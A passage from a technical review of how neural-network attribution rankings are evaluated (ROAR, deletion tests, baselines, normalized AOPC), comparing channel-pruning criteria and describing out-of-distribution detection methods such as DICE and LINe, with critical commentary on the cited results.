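| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 63.25 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 53.38 |

In the removal test, the three basic gradient methods generally did worse than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues say this holds for all three datasets and every share of pixels removed, but their figures show that guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets when they removed only 10 percent. Ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients without squaring them, also did badly overall.

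SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad were far better than random. The two are closely related because the variance equals the average square minus the square of the average, and the second term is small when the average gradient is small, as Hooker and colleagues found for many images. Positive and negative gradients cancelled out in the same way when Molchanov and colleagues ranked channels.

The second column nearly reverses the first. When the top pixels are kept, the basic methods beat random selection, while VarGrad does about 10 points worse than random. Hooker and colleagues considered this test less useful because most of the differences were small. But it shows that these gradients fail to beat random selection only when the top pixels are removed. VarGrad may do poorly because its top pixels cluster on one object, while a random tenth of the pixels gives a coarse view of the whole scene.

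### Why gradients did worse than chance

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the result to the use of signed scores. A signed ranking puts pixels that count strongly against the class at the bottom, so they are deleted last. These pixels often lie on the object itself. For example, part of an animal can be evidence for the correct species but still lower its probability, because it is even stronger evidence for a similar species. When only these pixels remain, a new network can learn to recognise the animal.

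Cai and colleagues reproduced the worse-than-random results on three small datasets. When they instead removed pixels by the absolute size of their scores, accuracy after retraining in one example was 6 percent lower than after random removal. Hooker and colleagues' results also support this explanation, since squaring the scores of the three basic methods, without any averaging, made those methods slightly better than random.

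*Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (Brocki and Chung, 2023) raises a more fundamental objection to ROAR, which earlier critics also made. Retraining produces a different network, whose accuracy depends on how much information remains in the images, whether or not the original network used it. Suppose a network recognises wolves only by the snow around them. A perfect ranking puts the snow first, but after the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the wolf. Accuracy hardly falls, so ROAR gives the perfect ranking a poor score.

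Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features can hide the effect of a deletion, and they vary the share of deleted pixels partly to detect this. They also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four carried information about the class. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 uninformative features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as these features were deleted, a drop they regard as misleading because the features carried no information about the class. With retraining, accuracy held up until all 12 were gone.

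But the drop without retraining was partly real, because the original model did rely on some of the features that ROAR correctly identified as uninformative. All 16 features contained noise from the same source in different amounts, so a linear model could use the uninformative ones to cancel noise in the others. If one feature is signal plus noise and another is the noise alone, subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal. Deleting the second then harms the model, even though that feature carries no information about the class on its own.

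Retraining a network after deleting features is a sensible way to test a ranking for someone who wants to prune channels and retrain anyway. It is less suitable for finding out what an existing network relies on.

As a compromise, Cai and colleagues keep the top pixels and retrain only the final classification layer, using 10 percent of the training images. Because the hidden layers don't change, the test stays closer to the original network, and it takes about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. They combine it with a test that removes pixels by absolute score, and measure the area between the two accuracy curves. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, integrated gradients scored 21.5, gradient times input 13.0, and the plain gradient 2.8. With a Swin transformer, integrated gradients scored only 3.3.

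They defend the new tests partly by pointing out that integrated gradients usually scores best on them, as they expect from theory. That argument is somewhat circular, because when integrated gradients fails on the transformer, they attribute the failure to the method and not to the test. Their explanation is still plausible, since opposing effects can cancel along the path from the baseline to the image.

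### Training on damaged images first

Brocki and Chung avoid retraining after deletion by preparing the network in advance with Feature Perturbation Augmentation, which damages some training images in the same way as the later test. The method selects about half of the training batches. For ImageNet and the food photographs, it draws a share between 0 and 30 percent for each selected batch, sets roughly that share of pixels, chosen at random, to zero, and adds blank squares up to 10 pixels wide. It trains the network only once and doesn't use any ranking to choose the pixels. Brocki and Chung then use the same network to compute the rankings and test them.

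This lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 74.7 percent on ImageNet, from 83.5 to 81.5 percent on the food photographs, and from 93.0 to 92.7 percent on CIFAR-10.

When the most relevant pixels were deleted first, the augmented network's class score fell more slowly than an ordinary network's. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, the ordinary network's score fell at once, but the augmented network's rose before it fell. The rise coincided with the deletion of pixels with negative scores, as one would expect if those pixels were evidence against the class. Brocki and Chung think the same benefit exists in ordinary networks but the disruption from blank pixels hides it. An existing training method that blanks out random rectangles did not produce the rise, so the damage in training probably has to resemble the damage in the test.

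The table gives the area between the two curves for the food photographs. A larger area is better.

| Ranking | Ordinary training | Augmented training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 15.5 | 24.8 |
| Gradient times input, signed | 8.7 | 66.0 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute value | 22.6 | 29.4 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 11.6 | 67.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 31.2 | 31.3 |

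Ignoring the sign doubles the area for integrated gradients in the ordinary network, but keeping the sign more than doubles it in the augmented network. Anyone who tested only the ordinary network would conclude that the signs are mostly noise, as some researchers have. All the methods beat the random ranking in both networks, unlike in ROAR.

These results contradict ROAR less than they seem to, because the two tests measure different outputs. Brocki and Chung record the score of one class, so evidence against that class belongs at the bottom of the ranking. ROAR records accuracy after retraining, so a pixel that helps to tell classes apart is useful whichever class it supports. In the three-unit example, a ranking by absolute size can't separate unit 1, which adds 1 to the score, from unit 3, which subtracts 1. If it puts unit 3 ahead of unit 1, the average gap shrinks from 2 to 0.67. SmoothGrad-Squared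 can therefore be among the best rankings in ROAR and still do worse than signed scores in Brocki and Chung's test.

Augmented training doesn't help someone who wants to study an existing network, because it produces a different network. Random damage during training also may not prepare a network for the deletions a ranking selects. Brocki and Chung suggest adding adversarial training, which exposes the network to changes designed to cause errors.

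Dropout is the closest equivalent for hidden units. It trains a layer with many different combinations of units missing, so the layer's deletion curves should contain fewer artefacts. But dropout also changes how much individual units matter, so the curves describe a network that works somewhat differently from one trained without it.

### A reference value that looks like a class

The result of a deletion test depends on what value replaces the deleted feature, even without retraining. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) applied the test to more than 15 ranking methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images. The order of the methods changed considerably with the replacement value.

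A deletion test can favour a ranking method simply because both treat absence in the same way. This has been proved even for a linear model. If deletion sets a feature to zero, the score changes by the weight times the feature's value, so gradient times input gives the best ranking. If deletion adds random noise to the feature instead, the change depends on the weight and the noise but not on the feature's value, so the plain gradient gives the best ranking. (The noise in the proof is never negative, so the order actually has to run from the lowest gradient to the highest.)

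Picard and colleagues also tested the network on images containing only the reference value. The network confidently assigned most of these images to a class, although they looked empty to people. Reference values that removed more information also tended to make the images stranger. The researchers therefore generated an image for each network that brings the activations just before the final layer close to zero.

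Setting every unit in the last hidden layer to zero leaves only the final layer's constants (its biases) in the class scores. Even this isn't neutral, because the constants can favour one class. In earlier layers, zero is even less certain to mean "no evidence", because later layers can turn a set of zeros into evidence for a class.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured how unevenly this affects classes. They worked with time series, in which each feature is the value at one point in time. For two networks and five ranking methods, they deleted up to half of each series in steps of 2 percent and averaged the gap between the two curves, using the probability of the predicted class. This degradation score ranges from −1 to 1. They then subtracted a penalty for unequal results:

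adjusted score = average score − ½ × |score for class 1 − score for class 0|

With two classes of equal size, the adjusted score is the lower of the two class scores, so it and the average are enough to work out both. The table gives both class scores for the network InceptionTime, with features ranked by ablation and replaced by zero.

| Dataset | Average score | Less affected class | More affected class |
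|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

In each dataset, the test works for one class, but for the other its result barely depends on the ranking. This is because the network has to give even a blank series one of the two labels. If the network labels a series of zeros class 0, deleting the important parts of a class 0 series won't change the prediction, however good the ranking is.

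The best reference value varied. On FordB, with the same network and ranking method, the adjusted score was 0.039 for a reference value of 0.5, 0.015 for 0 and −0.076 for −1. The series have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so none of these reference values is extreme. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and trying several replacements that push the network towards different classes.

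The ranking method might also actually work better for one class. To test this, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, made eight artificial datasets in which they knew where the relevant pattern was. Both classes had the same kind of pattern, but it was either stronger or longer in class 1. The rankings located the pattern better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but did better on the deletion test for class 0 in six. Across individual series, the average rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.291, depending on the dataset and class.

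This is a reason not to treat a deletion score as proof that a ranking has found the right features, but it doesn't prove that deletion misidentifies what the network uses. A network may recognise a long step in the signal by its edges alone, and a correct ranking would then leave out the middle of the step.

### Comparing scores from different networks

An AOPC of 0.6 may be excellent for one network and poor for another. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two linear models that both give a score of 1. Four features contribute 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to the score in the first model, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the second. Deleting the features in the correct order lowers the first model's score by a total of 0.4, then 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which averages 0.75. The average for the second model is 0.90. Both rankings are perfect, and the averages differ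 because the second model depends on fewer features.

Redundancy also limits the score, because deleting the first of two interchangeable features doesn't raise it, even when the ranking is perfect. In one of Edin and colleagues' examples with two such pairs, no order can score above 0.6. When both members of each pair are necessary, the maximum is 0.925. Among real language models tested on the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one and 0.8 for another.

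They therefore rescale each score using the lowest and highest values that any order could achieve:

normalised score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

After rescaling, both linear models score 1. For a single input and network, rescaling can't change which ranking method comes first, but it can change the result when we average over inputs or compare networks. Edin and colleagues warn that eleven studies may have reached wrong conclusions because they compare unnormalised scores across models.

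Finding the exact limits means trying every order, which is feasible only for about a dozen features. For longer inputs, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the few best partial orders. This still takes a lot of computation for hidden units, about 1.3 million runs of the network per image to find both limits with 512 channels and five partial orders.

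### What a careful test requires

The right order for a deletion test depends on the purpose of the ranking. If the goal is to find the units that a class depends on, the test should delete the most relevant units first, and the beginning of the curve matters most. Someone who wants to remove unneeded units should look at the curve for deleting the least relevant units first. That curve needs particular care, because its score is supposed to stay high until late in the test, when many features are already missing. Picard and colleagues found that 80 percent of the equivalent score for pixels came from images unlike the training data.

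The random control should delete units from the same layers in the same proportions, unlike Ghorbani and Zou's, and use several random orders. For a class ranking, the test also has to include images of other classes, as Bau and colleagues' balanced test does. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which includes a checklist for reporting such results, notes that the reference value affects both curves. If a ranking beats the control with only one reference value, the result may depend more on that value than on the units.

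Retraining is appropriate if the network will be retrained in practice. For an existing network, it's better to leave the weights alone and limit the artefacts by deleting only a few units at a time, as Shah and colleagues did when they removed 5 percent of the filters. The images used to test the ranking should also differ from those used to compute it.

Rankings made by deleting features should be the most likely to do well in a deletion test. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) says that ranking features by the effect of setting each to zero should in theory give the best possible result when the test measures changes in probability. This is true if the effects are additive, but it can fail if features can replace each other. Suppose the score is S = min(1, a + b) + 0.4c and all three activations are 1. Setting only a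 or only b to zero doesn't change S, so c ranks first. Deleting c, then a, then b lowers the score by 0.73 on average over the three steps, while deleting a and b before c lowers it by 0.80.

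## Whether unimportant channels can be pruned

Most people who prune a network retrain it afterwards, so they care less about the immediate damage than about how much of it retraining can repair. Yet pruning scores are usually designed to predict the immediate damage. Molchanov and colleagues, for example, judged gradient times activation by how well it matched the oracle, which ranks channels by the exact change in loss when each is removed. Feng, Tao and Wang (2026), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the oracle itself predicts how well the network performs after retraining.

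### Loss before retraining, accuracy after it

Feng and colleagues trained a network, removed a set of filters and recorded the loss on the training images. They then retrained the network and measured its accuracy on test images. They repeated this with many sets of filters and several kinds of network, training about 37,000 models in total. In most experiments they removed half of the filters in each layer in a single step.

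They compare the loss before retraining with the final accuracy using Kendall's correlation (τ) over all pairs of pruned networks. If the loss is a useful guide, the network with the lower loss ends up more accurate in most pairs, and τ is negative. A τ of −0.6 means this happens in 80 percent of pairs.

Feng and colleagues call oracle pruning valid if τ is below −0.2 and the p-value, the probability of getting a correlation that strong by chance, is below 5 percent. This threshold is lenient, since at a τ of −0.2, choosing the network with the lower loss is right for 60 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss.

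They also report an anomaly ratio, the share of pruned networks that end up more accurate than the one with the lowest loss before retraining. They expect a useful criterion to give a ratio well below 50 percent. But the ratio depends on how a single network ranks in accuracy. If the loss were unrelated to final accuracy, the lowest-loss network would be a random pick, and the ratio would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

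### From ten filters to three billion parameters

The smallest network, LeNet5-Mini, classifies handwritten digits and has ten filters in each of three convolutional layers. There are only 252 ways to remove five of a layer's ten filters, so Feng and colleagues could try them all. The table gives τ for pruning one layer.

| Filters removed | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
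| 20% | −0.60 | −0.76 | −0.71 |
| 50% | −0.51 | −0.51 | −0.60 |
| 70% | −0.19 | −0.44 | −0.19 |
| 80% | +0.24 | −0.44 | −0.09 |

The loss is a good guide when pruning is light, but it becomes a poor one as pruning gets heavier or covers more layers. τ was −0.05 when half of the filters were removed from each of the first two layers, and −0.14 when half were removed from each of the three. (Two layers allow 63,504 combinations, more than all the models in the study, so these figures must come from samples.) The correlation also weakened when Feng and colleagues used harder images or made the network deeper or wider.

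On larger networks they could only sample sets of filters at random.

| Network and images | τ | Anomaly ratio, % |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 25.3 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 71.2 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.19 | 36.9 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer), ImageNet | 0.16 | not computed |

None of these correlations is negative. If the sign for ResNet18 is printed correctly, the networks with the higher loss tended to end up slightly better. The value for the transformer comes from only ten pruned networks and could easily be due to chance. Feng and colleagues read the anomaly ratios as showing that oracle pruning is worse than random on VGG19 and better than random on the two ResNets. But ratios of 25, 37 and 71 percent are also about what one would expect if the loss were unrelated to the final result.

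The largest model was TinyLLaVA-3.1B, a language model that accepts images. The paper compared four ways of removing individual weights from it, each leaving about 2 billion parameters. After retraining, the four versions' scores hardly differed, though the two with the lowest loss after pruning scored lowest. The paper's averages over five tests are too high because the sum was divided by four; the correct averages run from 61.0 to 61.4. With one run per method, the fair conclusion is that all four did about equally well.

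### Comparing networks that are all broken

The losses for the vision transformer point to a weakness in the whole design. Right after pruning, all ten networks had a loss between 6.98 and 7.07. A network that gives each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes the same probability has a loss of log 1,000, or 6.91, so pruning had left all ten slightly worse than uninformed guessing. Feng and colleagues then retrained them for 300 passes through the data, so it's hardly surprising that the small differences between the networks before retraining failed to predict the outcome.

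Someone who prunes by a ranking wouldn't remove a random half of the filters. Even a thousand random halves of a large network are very unlikely to include one whose removal does as little damage as removing a set chosen filter by filter. The near-zero correlations therefore show that the loss can't be used to tell better removals from worse ones when the removals are random and heavily damaging. They are much weaker evidence about whether a carefully chosen set has an advantage over a random one. In LeNet5-Mini, where the damage was often small, the loss was informative.

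Laurent and colleagues compared carefully chosen sets of individual weights rather than channels. They removed 95.6 percent of the weights from two CIFAR-10 networks and 98.85 percent from a small digit-recognition network, then retrained. The table gives the increase in error rate, in percentage points, for each method's best settings.

| Network | Weight size, before retraining | First-order score, before retraining | Weight size, after retraining | First-order score, after retraining |
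|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network | 72.1 | 16.4 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| VGG11 | 56.2 | 5.9 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| ResNet18 variant | 74.1 | 26.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Before retraining, pruning by the first-order score works far better than deleting the smallest weights, but after retraining the two methods are nearly tied. On the CIFAR-10 networks, one pass through the training data erased the difference in training loss. Across all runs, the Spearman correlation between the change in loss at pruning and the final error was 0.67 for the digit network, 0.27 for VGG11 and 0.20 for the ResNet. The relationship weakens in larger networks, in agreement with Feng and colleagues.

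Random removal, however, left the two CIFAR-10 networks at 90 percent error even after retraining, which is chance for ten classes. So the choice of weights to remove matters, although with enough retraining it makes little difference which of several sensible criteria is used.

One reason may be that the loss counts damage that is easy to repair along with damage that isn't. When Salim and colleagues removed 30 percent of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its score for following instructions fell from 0.74 to 0.41, while its knowledge declined more gradually. They think much of the apparent decline in ability was a failure to answer in the expected form, and retraining on examples of instructions helped most. They found no benefit from computing the pruning score with the same loss they used for retraining. *Small LLMs* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which removing half of a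 language model's weights nearly broke it. After retraining on 50 billion tokens, the model was about as good as models pruned by other methods.

### Taylor scores and weight size under the same test

If the exact loss is a poor guide when the network is retrained, approximations to it are unlikely to do better. Feng and colleagues tested two common scores on a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-100. They again removed random sets of filters, then compared the total score of the removed parameters with final accuracy. The correlation was −0.006 for weight size and +0.046 for the Taylor score, which is gradient times activation or its equivalent for weights. A useful score would correlate negatively with accuracy, since removing more important parameters should hurt more.

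The data don't support the paper's conclusion that weight size behaves as expected and the Taylor score doesn't. The p-values are 0.91 and 0.39, so neither correlation differs detectably from zero, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer one score to the other.

Pruning in five rounds, with retraining in between, didn't make the loss a reliable predictor of the final result either. Feng and colleagues computed 20 correlations between the loss after each round and the final result. Only one was significant at the 5 percent level, which is the number expected by chance, and it had the wrong sign.

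Their results help explain why deleting filters with small weights has been so hard to improve on. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) compared several newer criteria under equal conditions and found them no better than weight size, while the length of retraining had a strong effect. Feng and colleagues retrained the pruned networks for only a tenth of the usual time and found that accuracy at that point was highly correlated with accuracy at the end. Someone with a few candidate networks can therefore retrain each one briefly and continue with the best.

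### When no retraining follows

Feng and colleagues limit their conclusion to pruning with retraining. They point to SparseGPT, a method for pruning language models without retraining, where scores derived from the loss do better than weight size. Laurent and colleagues' results before retraining also support this.

But they pruned in many small steps, and removing everything at once is riskier. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) ranked the layers of the language model Mistral-7B by how much accuracy fell when each was removed, and repeated the ranking as it removed layers. Some layers whose removal had at first raised accuracy later became neutral or useful, so a ranking made only at the start would have wrongly marked them for deletion.

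A good score alone also has limits. *Layerwise Decoupling for Stable Structured Sparsification of Fully Connected Layers* (2026) measured the largest share of neurons that various methods could remove while keeping accuracy above a threshold. Without retraining, that share fell by at least 22 percentage points for every method that scores neurons and removes them in one step, but by only 1 to 8 points for methods that push neurons towards zero during training. Many neurons are evidently removable only if the rest of the network can adjust.

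### Relevance and replaceability

How easily a network adjusts to losing a channel may depend on whether the remaining channels carry the same information. Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) distinguish this overlap from a channel's relation to the task in *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, five times each on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

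Local replaceability has two parts. One is input capture, which measures how much a channel's output varies with its input. Write sᵢ for the variance of channel i's output and m for the median variance in its layer. Then

input capture of i = ½ × log(1 + sᵢ/m)

The median channel gets ½ × log 2, or about 0.35. As Mozer and Smolensky noted, a constant can replace a unit whose output hardly varies, so channels with low input capture should be easy to prune.

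The other part is peer overlap. With ρᵢⱼ for the correlation between channels i and j of the same layer,

peer overlap of i = average of −½ × log(1 − ρᵢⱼ²) over all other channels j

A correlation of 0.1 contributes 0.005 to this average, 0.5 contributes 0.14 and 0.9 contributes 0.83, so a few strongly correlated channels raise it much more than many weakly correlated ones. A channel with high input capture and low peer overlap is hard to replace.

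Task relevance uses the same function:

task relevance of i = −½ × log(1 − ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation, across images, between the channel's mean activation and the margin. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

Because the correct class changes from image to image, correlation with the margin measures a channel's relevance to classification in general, not to one fixed class. A channel that responds only to tractors could be essential for recognising them and still correlate weakly with the margin, because only 1 percent of the images show tractors. Safaai and colleagues also ranked channels using a target that separates one class from the rest. That ranking was almost unrelated to the ranking by margin (Kendall correlation of 0.053).

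Task relevance also measures correlation rather than causal effect. A channel can vary with the margin even if later layers don't use it, and squaring ρ removes the distinction between channels that help the correct class and those that hurt it. The study's findings about task relevance therefore may not apply to rankings by ablation or gradient.

### Coupled before training, separate after it

In the trained networks, input capture and task relevance were practically unrelated. Their Spearman correlation within a layer averaged 0.012. The average was still no higher than 0.095 with each of the other targets Safaai and colleagues tried, including the one for a single class against the rest.

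In untrained networks with random weights, the two were strongly correlated (0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16). After ten passes through the training data, the correlation had dropped to 0.39 in ResNet-18 and 0.05 in VGG-16, and at the end of these runs it was 0.22 and 0.02. ResNet-18 therefore kept some of the correlation, although this isn't visible in the overall average of 0.012.

The high starting value probably means less than it seems to. Before training, the margin is an arbitrary mixture of the channels' outputs, so the channels that vary most tend to correlate with it most. After training, the margin reflects differences between classes, and a channel can vary a lot without helping to tell them apart. Safaai and colleagues use a simplified linear model to show why input capture and task relevance can differ. A channel's input capture increases as its weights turn towards the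 directions in which its input varies most, whereas its task relevance increases as they turn towards the directions that covary with the margin, after subtracting a part that only adds variance.

They also found that the Taylor score correlates with input capture at 0.48 in ResNet-18, 0.39 in VGG-16 and 0.30 in MobileNetV2. It usually correlates less with task relevance. So although the score is derived from the loss, it partly measures how much a channel varies.

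### Replacing a channel with its neighbours

To test whether a channel's replaceability predicts the damage from removing it, Safaai and colleagues set 2,720 channels to zero one at a time, without retraining, and measured the rise in loss. Channels with low input capture tended to be safer to remove, but the rank correlation was only 0.125. Adding a measure of how well a few peers can predict the channel raised the correlation to 0.171. Both correlations are too low to predict whether a particular channel is safe to remove.

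A second experiment gives clearer evidence. It replaced each removed channel with a linear prediction from eight other channels in the same layer, instead of leaving it at zero. Among channels whose removal had raised the loss by more than 0.001, this made the increase smaller in 84.3 percent of cases, with a median reduction of 68.7 percent. Much of the information in these channels is evidently available elsewhere in the layer.

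The accuracy of the prediction had a correlation of 0.423 with the share of damage repaired, compared with 0.225 for task relevance. Among channels of similar task relevance, the first correlation was 0.218, while input capture and task relevance did not correlate with the share repaired. It is almost inevitable that better predictions repair more damage. The more useful finding is that a channel's relevance is a poor guide to whether its neighbours could replace it.

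Someone has to make this substitution, either by supplying the prediction or by retraining the network. Until then, removing the channel does damage because the later layers still depend on it. With two interchangeable units, by contrast, removing either one leaves the output unchanged. Zeroing a single channel can therefore detect interchangeable units, but not redundancy that only retraining would exploit.

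The number of neighbours needed to predict a channel also changes with depth. In the early layers, 28 to 48 percent of channels have one neighbour that predicts them almost as well as all the others combined. In the deepest layers, 67 to 78 percent need ten or more. Comparing channels in pairs may therefore find most of the replaceable channels near the input but miss many near the output.

### Pruning by replaceability

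For the pruning test, Safaai and colleagues removed between 10 and 95 percent of the channels and retrained briefly, for at most 200 batches of images. They scored each method by the area under the curve of accuracy against computation saved. The best score based on replaceability beat the best one based on task relevance by 8.0 points on ResNet-18, 6.6 on VGG-16 and 10.1 on MobileNetV2, where 100 points would be a perfect area. A further comparison, over a somewhat narrower range of pruning, includes random removal:

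| Score used for pruning | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best replaceability score | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |
| Best task relevance score | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Taylor score | 0.349 | 0.482 | 0.329 |
| Weight size | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |

Replaceability beats task relevance on all three networks and on 11 further combinations of network and dataset. Choosing the score on some training runs and testing it on another gave almost the same results, so the advantage doesn't come from selecting the best of several scores after the fact.

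Random removal, shown in the last row, is about as good as the best relevance score on ResNet-18, and on VGG-16 it beats both families. It also beats the Taylor score on these two networks. A likely reason is that the methods rank all layers together. If a score's scale differs between layers, pruning by that score can remove almost all the channels from some layers, while random removal takes a similar share from each. Molchanov and colleagues had to rescale their scores for the same reason. The table therefore partly measures how well each method spreads the removals over the layers.

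This also qualifies the 8-point lead on ResNet-18, where the winning method uses gradients to help decide how much to remove from each layer. A simpler score based on input capture led the best relevance score there by only 1.9 points, and the simpler score's result had a standard error of 2.0 points. On the other two networks, the simpler score kept a clear lead.

On VGG-16, plain weight size did best, 9.7 points ahead of the best replaceability score in the main comparison. Safaai and colleagues suggest that weight size is a good substitute for input capture in this network. A channel's variance is its squared weight size times the variance per unit of weight, so if the second factor is similar for all channels, weight size determines their order. They note that the second factor varies much less in VGG-16 than in MobileNetV2, but by their own figures it varies even less in ResNet-18, where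 weight size does badly. Their explanation also doesn't easily account for why weight size does better than scores that use input capture directly.

When the same share of channels was removed from every layer, the best score for VGG-16 combined weight size and input capture. Input capture therefore helps even for VGG-16, and how the removed channels are spread across layers may explain much of why this network was an exception.

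The short retraining also affects the results. On a ResNet-50 with half of its channels removed, extending retraining from 50 to 200 batches raised accuracy from 21.5 to 45.9 percent for one replaceability method and from 8.1 to 22.5 percent for weight size, and neither network had finished recovering. Feng and colleagues retrained their CIFAR networks for 120 full passes through the data. With that much retraining, the advantage of replaceability might shrink, as the advantage of the first-order score did for Laurent and colleagues.

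### Are the largest weights the important ones?

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) ranked all the weights in a network by size and again by the accuracy lost when each one was set to zero. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight, so their results don't directly apply to channels. On two standard image collections, the top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by at most about 25 percent, compared with the 10 percent expected by chance. On charts of futures prices, the overlap was 42 percent.

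The low overlap is weaker evidence against ranking by weight size than it seems. The test sets contain 6,000 images, so accuracy can take only about 6,000 different values, while a ResNet-18 has some 11 million weights. Most weights must therefore tie when ranked by accuracy, and much of their order is due to noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by accuracy is more reliable in small networks.

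Changing many weights together avoids the problem, and tests that do this support weight size as a measure of importance. On CIFAR-10, adding the same small number to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered accuracy by 45.2 points, compared with 6.3 points for a random tenth and 1.3 points for the smallest tenth.

They then set each tenth to zero in turn, held it there, and retrained the rest for 20 passes through the data. Both ResNets stayed at chance on CIFAR-10 without the largest tenth, but recovered after losing any other. Within the largest tenth, the lasting damage came mostly from a narrow band around the top 0.1 percent. Chen and colleagues don't estimate how much the results vary between runs, so the exact position of that band is uncertain. Still, the experiment suggests that pruning by weight size works, despite being so crude, because it protects the few weights that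 retraining can't replace, and misordering the weights below them does little harm.

### Choosing a score for the purpose

Someone who wants to understand how a network recognises a class should rank channels by ablation or by signed gradient times activation, using that class's score. Replaceability and weight size don't measure relevance to a particular class. A channel with a near-duplicate may be what the network uses to recognise a waterfall, even if the duplicate could replace it after retraining. And a channel with no relevance to waterfalls may be essential for recognising another class.

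When a network is pruned without retraining, what matters is the immediate change in loss. Absolute first-order scores estimate this change reasonably well if one removes a few channels at a time and recomputes the scores after each step. The images used for scoring should cover every class the network still has to recognise.

When the pruned network will be retrained for a long time, weight size is a sensible default score because it requires no data, and more elaborate scores have rarely improved on it by much. The saved computation is better used to try several ways of dividing the removals among the layers, retraining each candidate for a tenth of the planned time and including a random choice with the same number of channels per layer. If only a short retraining is possible, replaceability scores are worth adding to the candidates, especially for networks such as ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2.

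## Discarding features to detect unfamiliar inputs

Some researchers discard features to find out whether an input belongs to any of the classes the network was trained on, whereas pruning is meant to leave the network's answers unchanged. A network trained to tell ten kinds of animal apart will still classify a photograph of a house number as one of them, often with high confidence. Out-of-distribution detection means catching such inputs, usually by computing a confidence score for each input and rejecting those below a threshold.

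### Measuring detection

Most studies report two measures. The false-positive rate at 95 percent true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. If 950 of 1,000 familiar images and 200 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones pass, the FPR95 is 20 percent. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. It doesn't depend on a threshold. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50 percent, and perfect separation gives 100 percent.

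The simplest confidence score is the highest softmax probability. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) improved on it with a method called ODIN and reported cutting the false-positive rate from 34.7 to 4.3 percent. Many later methods use the energy score instead:

energy score = log Σ exp(class score), summed over all classes

When one class score is well above the others, the energy score is almost equal to that score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the energy score reflects how high the class scores are overall. Class scores of 5 and 1 give the same softmax probabilities as 15 and 11, but the energy score is about 5 for the first pair and 15 for the second.

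### Irrelevant units as noise

In *DICE*, Sun and Li (2021) proposed that units irrelevant to a class make its score less reliable on unfamiliar images. On a familiar image, a few units supply most of the predicted class's score. An unfamiliar image can also activate many of the other units, in ways that vary widely between images, and the final layer adds their contributions to the score.

DICE therefore ranks the weights of the final layer by their average contribution, the weight times the unit's mean activation over the training images. At this layer the weight is the gradient of the class score, so the contribution is gradient times activation. DICE sets the lowest-ranked weights to zero and computes the energy score with the remaining weights. Images that pass the test go through the original final layer, so classification accuracy doesn't change.

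The variances of independent contributions add. Suppose the scores of unfamiliar images have a mean of 6 and a variance of 9, of which 5 comes from irrelevant units, and that 95 percent of familiar images score above 9. If the unfamiliar images' scores are normally distributed, about 16 percent of them are also above 9. Removing the irrelevant units lowers the standard deviation from 3 to 2, which reduces that share to about 7 percent.

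This argument assumes that the average scores and the threshold stay the same. Removing independent units that matter would also reduce the variance, so the ranking has to preserve the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-100, Sun and Li measured a gap of 6.67 with all weights in place and 7.92 with 90 percent of them removed.

The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-50 and four collections of unfamiliar photographs: plants (iNaturalist), two sets of scenes (SUN and Places) and textures. Removing 70 percent of the weights lowered the average FPR95 from 58.41 to 34.75 percent.

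### LINe and the units that matter to the predicted class

*LINe* (Ahn, Park and Kim, 2023) chooses a different mask for each predicted class. For each class, it scores every unit by the absolute value of gradient times activation, averaged over that class's training images. When the network predicts a class for a new image, LINe sets the units with the lowest scores for that class to zero. It then multiplies the unit scores by the final layer's weights to decide which weights to remove, and computes the energy score.

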